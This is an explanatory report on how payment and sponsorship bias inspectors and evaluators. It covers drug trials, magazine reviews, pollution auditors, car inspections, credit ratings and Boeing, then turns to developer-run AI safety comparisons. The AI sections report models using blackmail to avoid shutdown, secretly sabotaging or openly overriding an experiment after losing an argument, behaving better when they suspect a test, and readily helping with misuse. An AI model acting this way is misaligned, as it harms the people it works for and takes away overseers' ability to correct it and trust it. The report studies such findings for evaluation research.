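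To get a new drug approved in the US, a company has to report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so the FDA's files can reveal results missing from medical journals. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier study in which they compared the files with journals for 12 antidepressants. Some trials had gone unpublished because of their results, and some published reports had left out unfavourable outcomes. These omissions made the drugs look more effective against a placebo than they were.

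### What trial registration changed

In 2005 a committee of editors from leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register a trial in advance if they wanted to publish it in those journals. Outsiders can see when a registered trial never produces a paper, so it is harder for a company to hide bad results by pretending to have no results, as sellers do in Dye's model.

Oostrom found that the sponsor's advantage was significantly smaller after the requirement began. It was also smaller in trials registered in advance than in other trials. Standards for reporting and transparency were changing at the same time, so registration may not explain the whole difference, but the result fits her finding that unpublished trials were the main problem.

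Company-funded trials usually favoured the company even when most of them were registered. In the 2011 trials that Flacco and colleagues studied, companies had registered 86% of the trials they funded, and 83% came out favourably. Some of those results probably reflected better drugs or easier targets, which registration does not prevent. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reported that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding. Highly cited trials are not typical, though, and a striking success probably attracts more citations than a failure.

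### Reviews in publications that sell advertising

Magazines rarely charge companies for reviewing their products, but many sell advertising to those companies. Reuter and Zitzewitz (2005), in *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, studied which mutual funds five American publications recommended between 1997 and 2002. Mutual funds suit this kind of study because researchers can observe a fund's costs and past returns, and later check how it performed.

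On average, 84% of the companies that had spent more than $1 million on advertising in *Money* magazine over the previous year had at least one fund on its annual list of 100, compared with 7% of companies that had spent nothing. Most of that gap is misleading, since big advertisers also manage more funds. An individual fund's chance of making the list was 3.0% if its company was a big advertiser and 1.3% if its company had spent nothing.

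Reuter and Zitzewitz then adjusted for returns, costs, size, independent ratings and the company's total advertising spending. In all three personal finance magazines, companies that had advertised more in that magazine still got more recommendations. The researchers estimated that advertising had changed eight or nine of the 100 funds on *Money*'s list. They found no such link at the *New York Times* or the *Wall Street Journal*, where fund companies provided less than 4% of advertising revenue, compared with 15% to 28% at the magazines.

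The researchers checked whether readers wanted to hear about the funds they saw advertised. Such interest would have increased both good and bad mentions, but advertising increased good mentions significantly more. Companies that had started advertising in *Money* in the six months before its list came out were also more likely to appear on it.

The bias cost readers little, since the funds that the magazines would probably have chosen without advertisers' influence did about as well afterwards as the funds they did choose. Independence did not guarantee good advice. In the same period, the American stock funds that Consumer Reports recommended earned 0.13 percentage points a month less than similar funds, though the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for risk.

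Wine ratings show a smaller effect. *Wine Spectator* sells advertising and its competitor *Wine Advocate* does not, so Jonathan Reuter used *Wine Advocate*'s scores to adjust for differences in quality. After this adjustment, advertisers' wines rated just under one point higher in *Wine Spectator* than other wines. The unadjusted averages were nearly equal, at 87.50 points for advertisers' wines and 87.58 for others, and The Wine Economist's *Do Advertised Wines Get Higher Ratings?* (2009) took them as evidence that there was no significant bias. Reuter found only weak evidence that *Wine Spectator* had helped advertisers by tasting their wines again, and the adjusted difference may just reflect different tastes at the two magazines.

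Car magazines test competing cars against one another. In *Media Bias and Advertising*, Dewenter and Heimeshoff (2014) collected the results of such tests in the German magazine *Auto, Motor und Sport* from 1992 to 2007 and counted each carmaker's advertising pages. After adjusting for price, horsepower, boot space and other features, they found that cars scored higher when their makers advertised more.

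The size of this effect is uncertain, because the estimate more than doubled when the researchers changed how they adjusted for the magazine's choice of cars. They used carmakers' sales and new releases to predict advertising, to separate the effect of advertising on scores from the effect of scores on advertising. But a carmaker launching a new model may advertise more and also have a better car, and boot space and horsepower don't capture everything a tester would notice.

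Advertising may also affect which cars magazines test. In *More ads more revs* (2015), the same two researchers found that two leading German car magazines were more likely to review cars from makers that advertised more.

Advertisers may benefit most from what a publication leaves out. In *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, Beattie, Durante and colleagues (2021) found that between 2000 and 2014, American newspapers gave less coverage to safety recalls by carmakers that advertised with them.

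### Applying the results to AI

None of these researchers assigned sponsors or advertisers at random. Their studies show that products often do better when the maker has paid, by margins ranging from almost nothing to large, but the strength of the evidence that the money caused the difference depends on how well the researchers adjusted for other factors. Oostrom's evidence is the strongest because she held the drugs constant. Experiments that changed who paid the inspector test cause more directly.

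Her method would be hard to repeat for AI models. It needs many comparisons of the same two products under different sponsors. Effexor and Prozac were on the market together long enough for 17 such comparisons, but AI developers often replace a model within months. Researchers also have no equivalent of the FDA's files in which to check how many safety tests a developer ran and did not publish.

Oostrom puts the average cost of a late-stage drug trial at $35 million, which limits how many a company can run and quietly abandon. An AI developer can repeat many automated safety tests for a tiny fraction of that and publish only the best result. If unpublished results cause most of the bias in drug trials, the problem could be worse for AI. But outsiders can also repeat those tests cheaply if they can get the same version of the model.

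## Inspectors paid or housed by the firms they inspect

Researchers who studied drug trials and magazine reviews could not control who paid for them, but four economists working with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat could change how factories got their pollution auditors. They made this change for about half of a group of factories, chosen at random, and had independent engineers check the auditors' readings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, reported that auditors became far more truthful once they no longer depended on the factories for work and pay.

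### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to submit an audit every year. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and boiler exhaust, and reports to the factory and the regulator. This is a conformity assessment because the regulator wants to know whether each reading is within a legal limit.

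The rules already included some safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false reports. But the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

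The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Nothing changed for 240 of them. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew this could happen but not when.
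- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced visits to a sample of the factories that still hired their own auditors. The difference between an auditor's reading and the engineers' is a direct estimate of the auditor's leniency, which researchers in other fields can rarely get.

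Auditors hired by the factories reported that 93% of readings for particles in the exhaust were within the limit, but the engineers found that only 41% were. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Auditors hired by the factories also understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations, and the new arrangement removed about 70% of this bias.

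Auditing firms that worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more violations at the factories the researchers had assigned to them than at the factories that had hired them. The improvement therefore did not come just from more honest firms joining the experiment.

The false readings would also have distorted a ranking of the factories. Auditors hired by the factories reported 73% of their particle readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. The engineers also found more factories far below the limit. An auditor who invents a figure just under the limit gives a heavily polluting factory and a very clean one almost the same score, so the errors do not cancel out in a comparison.

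About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories with assigned auditors than at the others. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, probably because the regulator often shut down factories for extreme violations but seldom for small ones. The pollution result is less certain than the one about false reports, because its standard error was 0.10 and capping the most extreme readings reduced the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

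Roughly 30% of the factories in each group submitted no audit in a given year. Duflo and colleagues suspected that, among the factories that hired their own auditors, some especially dirty ones were avoiding the audit. An honest auditor cannot correct for missing audits, just as an honest evaluator cannot correct for results that a developer never publishes.

### Why the experiment does not isolate payment

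The researchers changed who chose the auditor, who paid and how much, and who checked the work, all together. They had too few factories to test each change separately, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from moving payment to a central pool.

Duflo and colleagues also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. If factories could still choose their auditors, they could pick lenient ones even if the auditors were paid from a pool. If nobody repeated the measurements, auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings.

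Auditors in the new arrangement already reported more pollution in the first year, before they could earn a bonus for accuracy. When the bonus began, the pollution they reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the existing trend. There was also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at factories outside the new arrangement if the engineers had recently checked their work, perhaps because they expected checks there too. The researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonus or compare random groups of recently checked auditors, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

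### Garages that test their customers' cars

In many places, drivers pay a private garage to check that their car meets exhaust limits. The driver wants a pass, and a false one mostly harms other people who breathe the air.

Every year, California officials tested about 2,500 randomly chosen cars at the roadside, with no consequences for the drivers. The economist Thomas Hubbard compared these tests with private garages' inspections to measure the garages' leniency. According to his later summary in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (2001), inspectors at private garages cut the failure rate for similar cars from about 40% to about 20%.

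Garages could have made money by failing cars and then repairing them, but they also wanted customers to come back. Drivers were 30% more likely to choose a garage where their car had previously passed than one where it had failed. Hubbard estimated that failing one more car a month would eventually cost a garage about $47 a month in inspection profits. The leniency disappeared for newer cars tested at dealers, where warranties covered repairs and drivers had less to lose from a failure.

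Chain stores and garages with many inspectors failed more cars. Hubbard's explanation was that an inspector in a large garage gains less personally when a customer returns. An evaluation firm could similarly keep the people who judge a model from depending on its developer's next contract, although the firm itself would still want the business.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined whether competition makes garages more lenient. It used 28 million tests at 11,423 testing stations in New York State, where the government fixed the price, so stations could not compete on it. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, from an average of 93%. This effect is small, equivalent to passing roughly one in every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed.

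Two further comparisons suggest that some of these passes were false. Competition raised pass rates for cars from 2000 and earlier, whose warning systems were easier to reset before a test, but had almost no effect on newer cars. Stations that tested only their own organisation's fleet, and so had no outside customers to lose, did not become more lenient when there were more other stations nearby.

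A study in Chile found a much larger effect. The government there decides how many companies may run inspection stations in each area and sets prices through public tenders. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) used more than 15 million inspections of older cars to study what happened when a new competitor arrived. The pass rate for the exhaust test at existing stations rose by about 5 percentage points from an average of 90%, so they rejected about half as many cars. Air pollution in these areas rose by about 20%.

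The increase was largest where a single company had previously done all the inspections. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the small effect in New York, where most drivers already had several stations to choose from. The government did not add competitors at random, since it mainly wanted capacity for more cars. But the researchers followed the same cars and companies over time. Pass rates started to rise about six months before the new competitor opened, as if the existing stations were trying to build a reputation for easy inspections.

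The Chilean result helps to separate the effect of drivers paying for the inspection from the effect of their being able to choose the station. Drivers paid before and after the competitor arrived, but the stations became more lenient when drivers could go elsewhere.

### When issuers began to pay for credit ratings

In July 1974, Standard & Poor's (S&P), one of the largest credit rating agencies, stopped charging the investors who used its ratings and began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had charged issuers since 1970. Because both agencies often rated the same bond, researchers could use Moody's rating to allow for changes in the bond market.

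Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference between the agencies disappeared. The higher rating saved the issuer an estimated $51,000 a year in interest. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid larger fees or had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if S&P was trying to please them.

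But a higher rating can be just as accurate. According to *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors, and gave earlier warning, possibly because companies share more confidential information with agencies they hire. Access to such information is also the best argument for letting an evaluator work closely with an AI developer.

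Both findings could be correct, since an agency with better information could rank bonds by risk more accurately while rating all of them slightly too high. But Jiang and colleagues found that the increase in ratings was uneven, so it could also have changed the ranking.

More recent comparisons don't clearly favour either way of paying. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P, paid by issuers, was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors. Fitch, which issuers also pay, was more lenient than Egan-Jones and no more accurate.

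Investors can also want inflated ratings. Banks and insurers often have to hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so they benefit if a risky bond with a high yield gets a high rating. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Having AI customers pay for evaluations might create a similar problem if a customer had already built its product on one model and needed a good report to satisfy a regulator.

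### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees approve some designs and parts on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees can see internal tests and talk to the engineers every day, but Boeing pays them. This makes them more like an AI developer's in-house safety team than like outside evaluators working in its offices.

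Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after automated software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. Before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to the software, while federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four. The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had not shared this result with the FAA, although no rule required it to, Business Jet Traveler reported.

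The committee also documented several cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA failed to pass important safety information on to the agency, according to AirInsight. They had enough access to notice problems, and some had raised their concerns inside Boeing.

The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* covers a 2016 Boeing survey about pressure on these employees. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey did not measure how often employees changed a decision under pressure, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. But employees who are afraid to report pressure are also unlikely to report bad news reliably. In June 2019 and March 2020, the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible pressure on these employees (Claims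 Journal, 2020).

Inspectors on the public payroll can still be overruled by managers who are influenced by the company being inspected. The committee found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

Boeing later changed who managed the employees acting for the FAA, to make interference harder. In February 2024, the FAA published the findings of an expert panel that had reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. The Air Current reported that the panel thought the new structure was better but still allowed retaliation, particularly through salaries and decisions about whom to furlough.

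Some employees told the panel that they did not get a raise they were expecting after reporting safety concerns, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. 6abc's *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation* (2024) reported that others said managers had treated them differently or moved them to other work. Boeing said it strictly prohibits retaliation. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

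These inquiries looked for failures after two disasters. They did not compare Boeing's system with one in which FAA staff did all the work, or count the faults that Boeing's employees caught before an aircraft flew. They are good evidence of how an employer can pressure an inspector, but not of how much less safe the aircraft were as a result.

### Government inspectors stationed on site

Nuclear and bank inspectors are closer to the embedded evaluators now starting work at AI companies, because they have an office at the company but work for someone else. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. The commission must by law recover nearly all of its budget through fees from the companies it regulates, but a plant's owner cannot choose the inspectors, refuse to pay the fees or remove an inspector for writing a critical report.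 Inspectors may stay at one plant for no more than seven years, so they don't become too close to its staff.

Inspectors with daily access to a plant can still miss a danger. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors had known about signs of the leak, including acid deposits, but had not realised how serious it was. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the commission should have identified or prevented the damage.

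Bank examiners have also seen warning signs without following them up. In January 2010, the lead federal examiner at Wells Fargo raised 700 whistleblower complaints with a senior executive, many about employees gaming their sales targets. The examiner's agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, admitted in a 2017 review that it had no record of investigating further. Employees kept opening accounts without customers' permission. The practice became widely known only after the *Los Angeles Times*, which had less access than the examiners but was free to publish, reported on the bank's sales culture in 2013 and Los Angeles sued the bank in 2015.

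Loyalty may explain some of this. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up in their own organisation. One person told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim relied on interviews, so we can't tell from his report how often deference changed an examiner's conclusions.

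An inspector may also hope for a job at the company. In 2004, Senate investigators reported that the lead federal examiner at Riggs Bank had advised against formal action over the bank's weak controls on money laundering and later went to work there. Congress then required senior examiners to wait a year after leaving government before working for a bank they had recently overseen.

Federal bank regulators generally move the lead examiner of a large bank after about five years. Rotation limits how long friendships or lenient habits can last, but it also removes people who understand a complicated company. In 2014, the Federal Reserve's inspector general partly blamed a loss of knowledge among supervisors for their failure to examine a JPMorgan office before it lost more than $6 billion. No regulator seems to have tested rotation by assigning some inspectors to move and others to stay. In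 Gujarat, auditing firms had to leave a factory after three years, but false reporting was still widespread, probably because the next firm also needed the factory's business.

### Choosing, paying and checking

The inspectors in these cases differ in more than who pays them.

| Inspector | Who chooses | Who pays | What the inspected party can do about a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditor, usual arrangement | Factory | Factory | Hire another auditor |
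| Gujarat auditor, experiment | Researchers, at random | Central pool | Cannot replace the auditor |
| Only inspection company in a Chilean area | Government | Driver | Repair the car |
| One of several companies in a Chilean area | Driver | Driver | Go to a competitor |
| Boeing employee acting for the FAA | Boeing, under FAA rules | Boeing | Withhold a raise or reassign the employee |
| Resident nuclear inspector | Regulator | Plant owners, through compulsory fees | Complain to the regulator |

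Payment seems to bias inspectors most when the company being inspected can withhold it. In Chilean areas with only one inspection company, drivers pay for the test but have no nearby alternative, and these companies were much stricter than those with competitors. S&P's switch is the closest example here to a change in payment alone, but it also gave issuers a new way to pressure the agency, by withholding its fees. If this is right, having someone other than the developer choose the evaluator could reduce bias even if the developer still paid a compulsory fee. However, the evidence for that comes from car inspections, which take minutes and require little help from the driver.

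A developer can also retaliate without withholding the fee, by cutting off an embedded evaluator's access, delaying answers to questions or declining to renew the arrangement. Individual evaluators may have their own reasons to avoid conflict, especially if they hope the developer will hire them later. A contract that protects their organisation would not remove those reasons.

Repeating the measurements would be the hardest safeguard to copy in AI evaluation. The engineers in Gujarat could return to the same boiler about ten days later and measure the same pollutants with the same equipment. Outsiders can repeat automated safety tests similarly, but much of what an embedded evaluator learns comes from weeks of reading internal documents and talking to staff. To check those conclusions, a second team would need the developer to grant it similar access.

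## Comparisons of rival AI models made or funded by developers

AI developers have begun to publish safety comparisons that include their competitors' models. The developer typically writes the test, runs it and decides what to publish, which consumer testers don't let manufacturers do. No published study appears to have measured how much the resulting rankings differ from those an independent evaluator would produce. But the comparisons show many of the choices that affected their results, and some of those choices hurt the developer itself.

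### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's released models, and they published the results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It accessed the Claude models through the public interface that paying customers use, although both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

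OpenAI said it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", partly because it knew its own models much better. Some models still did better than others in its tests.

| What OpenAI tested | Which models did best | What may have tilted the result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to an operator's instructions when a user pushes against them | Both Claude models, slightly ahead of o3 | Testers had found the prompts by attacking OpenAI's models |
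| Resisting disguised harmful requests | o3 and o4-mini, slightly ahead of Claude | The scoring program made more mistakes about Claude |
| Tutoring in maths without giving away the answer | o3, and Sonnet 4 with reasoning off | OpenAI left out a control that Claude lacks |
| Answering factual questions from memory | Depends on the cost of a wrong answer | The question writers had looked for questions that ChatGPT found hard |
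| Behaving honestly under pressure in simulated jobs | o3 and Sonnet 4 | Testers had built most scenarios against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models |

A developer's testers spend much of their time attacking their own company's models, which can make those models look worse in a comparison. In OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions, for example, people had found conversations that might break particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed them to Claude. Suppose models A and B each fail on 10% of all possible attacks, and a tester keeps 100 attacks that worked on A. If the two models' weaknesses are unrelated, A will fail on all 100 and B on only about 10. OpenAI's test was less extreme, but Claude's narrow lead in it is still weaker evidence than it appears.

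The simulated jobs had a similar problem, because their designers had tuned most of them against models such as o3-mini. OpenAI worked with Apollo Research on the 13 scenarios and ran each one 100 times per model. In one, a model has information that its research funding depends on a test's success rate staying low, and the evaluators check whether it plants bugs to lower the rate. Despite the tuning, OpenAI found almost no difference between its own models and Anthropic's. Scenarios tuned against Claude might have given a different result.

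For the disguised requests, OpenAI used 60 forbidden questions with about 20 variations of each, or roughly 1,200 prompts per model. A program scored the answers and put OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini slightly ahead of the Claude models. OpenAI's staff then read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that scoring errors explained most of their own models' lead. The program scored blunt refusals correctly but often got subtler ones wrong. In one case, a landlord asked how to turn away families and disabled people without saying so. Claude Opus 4 listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants, and the program scored this as a failure.

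The maths test shows how testing every model the same way can misrepresent the protection customers get. OpenAI's models accept a separate "developer message" with instructions that rank above the user's. OpenAI left this message out of the test because Claude had no equivalent. With it, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 rose above 0.75, so businesses that used it got better protection than the comparison showed.

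On factual questions, the ranking depends on a value judgement. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in some tests, while OpenAI's models nearly always tried to answer. In one of the tests, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and both Claude models. Suppose model A answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 right, while model B answers all 100 and gets 50 right. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses c points, the scores are

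A = 15 − 15c and B = 50 − 50c

Deducting half a point for each wrong answer gives B the higher score, 25 against A's 7.5, but deducting two points puts A ahead, with −15 against B's −50. OpenAI considered a refusal better than an error, but also criticised Claude's refusals for limiting its usefulness.

Anthropic's half of the exchange covered different behaviour, including flattery, blackmail and help with crime. According to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, o3 behaved better than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse, such as making drugs or planning terrorist attacks, much more readily than the Claude models. All the models sometimes used blackmail to avoid a shutdown in scenarios designed to encourage it.

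Anthropic acknowledged several features of its tests that could have favoured Claude. Claude models did much of the scoring. Most tests communicated with the models in a text format that did not follow OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have disadvantaged OpenAI's reasoning models. Some tests relied on writing the beginning of a model's answer for it, which OpenAI's public interface did not allow.

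The companies agreed on some points that at least one of them had reason to dispute. OpenAI found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 easier to trick than its reasoning models, and Anthropic found the same two models too willing to help with misuse. Anthropic ranked o3 above Opus 4 on most measures, and OpenAI likewise found that o3 schemed less. In the antipsychotic trials, by contrast, rival sponsors often reached opposite conclusions about the same two drugs. But OpenAI and Anthropic each knew that the other was about to publish, which may have made both more careful.

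OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out, and it used its report to describe the new model's improvements in several areas where the older models had done badly. Anthropic had not tested GPT-5. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that Anthropic barred OpenAI from its services that same month in a dispute over terms of use. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that both companies called the dispute unrelated to the tests. The two companies do not appear to have published a second exchange.

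### Anthropic's Petri audits

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that automates much of this testing. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language. An "auditor" model plays the user, invents the documents and tools the scenario needs, and tries to draw bad behaviour out of the model being tested. A "judge" model then reads the transcript and scores it.

Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 scenarios. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly better than GPT-5. Both scored around 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the worst models scored about 0.44. Anthropic called the evaluation "very provisional" and warned that Sonnet 4.5 tended to speculate about whether someone was testing it. If it behaved better when it suspected a test, the audit made it look safer than it was, and even a slight overstatement would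 have been enough to put it ahead of GPT-5.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) dealt with part of this problem. Researchers rewrote scenarios to make them more believable and added a program that asked the auditor to redo unrealistic messages. In Claude models, these changes reduced signs of test awareness by a median of 47%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 each audited every model in 181 scenarios. Judge models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then scored each model's 362 transcripts, giving 1,086 scores per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 shared the best results.

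A panel of judges can reduce favouritism without removing it. Suppose each judge raises the scores of its own company's models by 0.06. If Claude were the only judge, Claude models would gain 0.06 over the others. If the scores are averaged across three judges, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each company's models gain 0.02, so the comparison among those three companies is fair. But xAI, which makes Grok, has no judge on the panel, so its models are still at a 0.02 disadvantage.

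Even when rivals' models act as judges, the developer still wrote the scenarios. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. If its researchers fix the problems that Petri finds, new Claude models may improve more in Petri's scenarios than elsewhere, an advantage that models from a rival that doesn't use Petri would lack. A developer's own tests can therefore make its models look safer relative to rivals' if it trains them to fix the failures those tests find. The tests can also make its models look less safe if they are built from attacks that worked on those models. An outsider who sees only the final scores can't tell which effect is larger.

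In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people in the industry and beyond would see its results as neutral (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). A neutral owner can stop one developer from rewriting the tool in its own favour, but whoever runs a comparison still chooses the models, settings and scenarios. The code is public, so outsiders can check Anthropic's rankings. The UK's AI Security Institute has used Petri to study whether models would sabotage AI research, but not to check those rankings.

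Developers also compare their models with rivals' in system cards. In its card for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic stated that the model "shows more aligned behavior than models from other developers". Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published that September, that it ran most of the tests itself but generally took competitors' figures from their own publications or public leaderboards. This avoids the risk of Anthropic testing rivals' models badly, but small gaps between the figures may reflect unequal effort in testing.

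### When the researchers refuse to rank

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models from six developers but warned readers not to treat the results as a ranking. The team included researchers from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. In one scenario, a model working at an AI company had objected to an experiment and lost the argument. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times per model and used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to sort the outcomes.

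Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 took a small covert action in one. The other ten models did nothing covert in 200 runs. However, the researchers had developed the scenario mainly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A version adapted to GPT-5.5 might have led GPT-5.5 to sabotage the experiment instead. Twenty runs per model are also too few to rule out occasional sabotage. A model that sabotages 10% of the time would have about a 12% chance of showing none in 20 runs (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

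The ranking changes if it counts all unauthorised actions, including those the model disclosed. Claude Opus 4.6 intervened openly in 13 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11, compared with seven for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's models therefore look excellent when judged on secret sabotage, but rather worse when judged on whether they override the people in charge. Lynch and colleagues reported both counts, so readers can choose which measure to use.

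### Anthropic's test of political bias

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compared six models on political even-handedness. Anthropic's researchers wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with the two requests in each pair coming from opposite political sides. A model scored well if it helped both sides with similar depth and evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own.

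| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | Its own |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% | Its own |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% | Its own |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | Its own |

A Claude grader therefore put two rivals nominally ahead of Claude, although Anthropic considered the top four about equal. The gap of five or six points between Claude and GPT-5 is harder to interpret. Anthropic tested Claude with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation, and had recently updated it to ask for political balance. It tested GPT-5 without one. Anthropic disclosed this difference and said that system prompts can noticeably affect the scores, so some or all of the gap could be due to the prompt. Gemini scored highest of all without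 one, but that doesn't show how much a prompt would have helped GPT-5.

Anthropic also checked whether the choice of grader mattered. GPT-5 graded a sample of the same answers and agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the pairs. Graders would often agree by chance, because most answers were even-handed. Two graders who each approved 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). Human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%.

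The two graders' average scores for each model had a correlation of 0.86. With so few models, one very low score such as Llama 4's can produce a high correlation even if the graders disagree about how to rank the top models. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that the graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes approved a pair of answers in which one was polite and neutral but avoided the request, while Claude marked the pair down. Both are defensible readings of "even-handed", and the choice between them affects how far behind Llama 4 appears.

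Eleven days after publication, Anthropic corrected another figure, raising the share of Sonnet 4.5's answers that acknowledged opposing views from 28% to 35%. The correction moved Sonnet 4.5 from below Grok 4 (34%) and Llama 4 (31%) to just above both. Nothing suggests that the new figure is wrong, but even accurate corrections can tilt a comparison if staff check their own model's disappointing scores more often than a rival's.

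### Whether AI judges favour their own answers

Experiments on older models suggest that AI judges sometimes favour their own work. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared models' verdicts with people's. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and an early version of Claude gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference. The researchers thought they had too little data to establish that this was bias, since a model and a person can disagree about quality for other reasons.

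In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether models favour their own writing because they recognise it. They showed models pairs of summaries and asked each model which one it had written and which was better. Without special training, GPT-4 identified its own summaries about 73% of the time. When the researchers trained models to be better or worse at recognising their own writing, the models' preference for their own summaries rose or fell accordingly. This suggests that hiding the authors' names will not make an AI judge neutral if it can recognise its own style.

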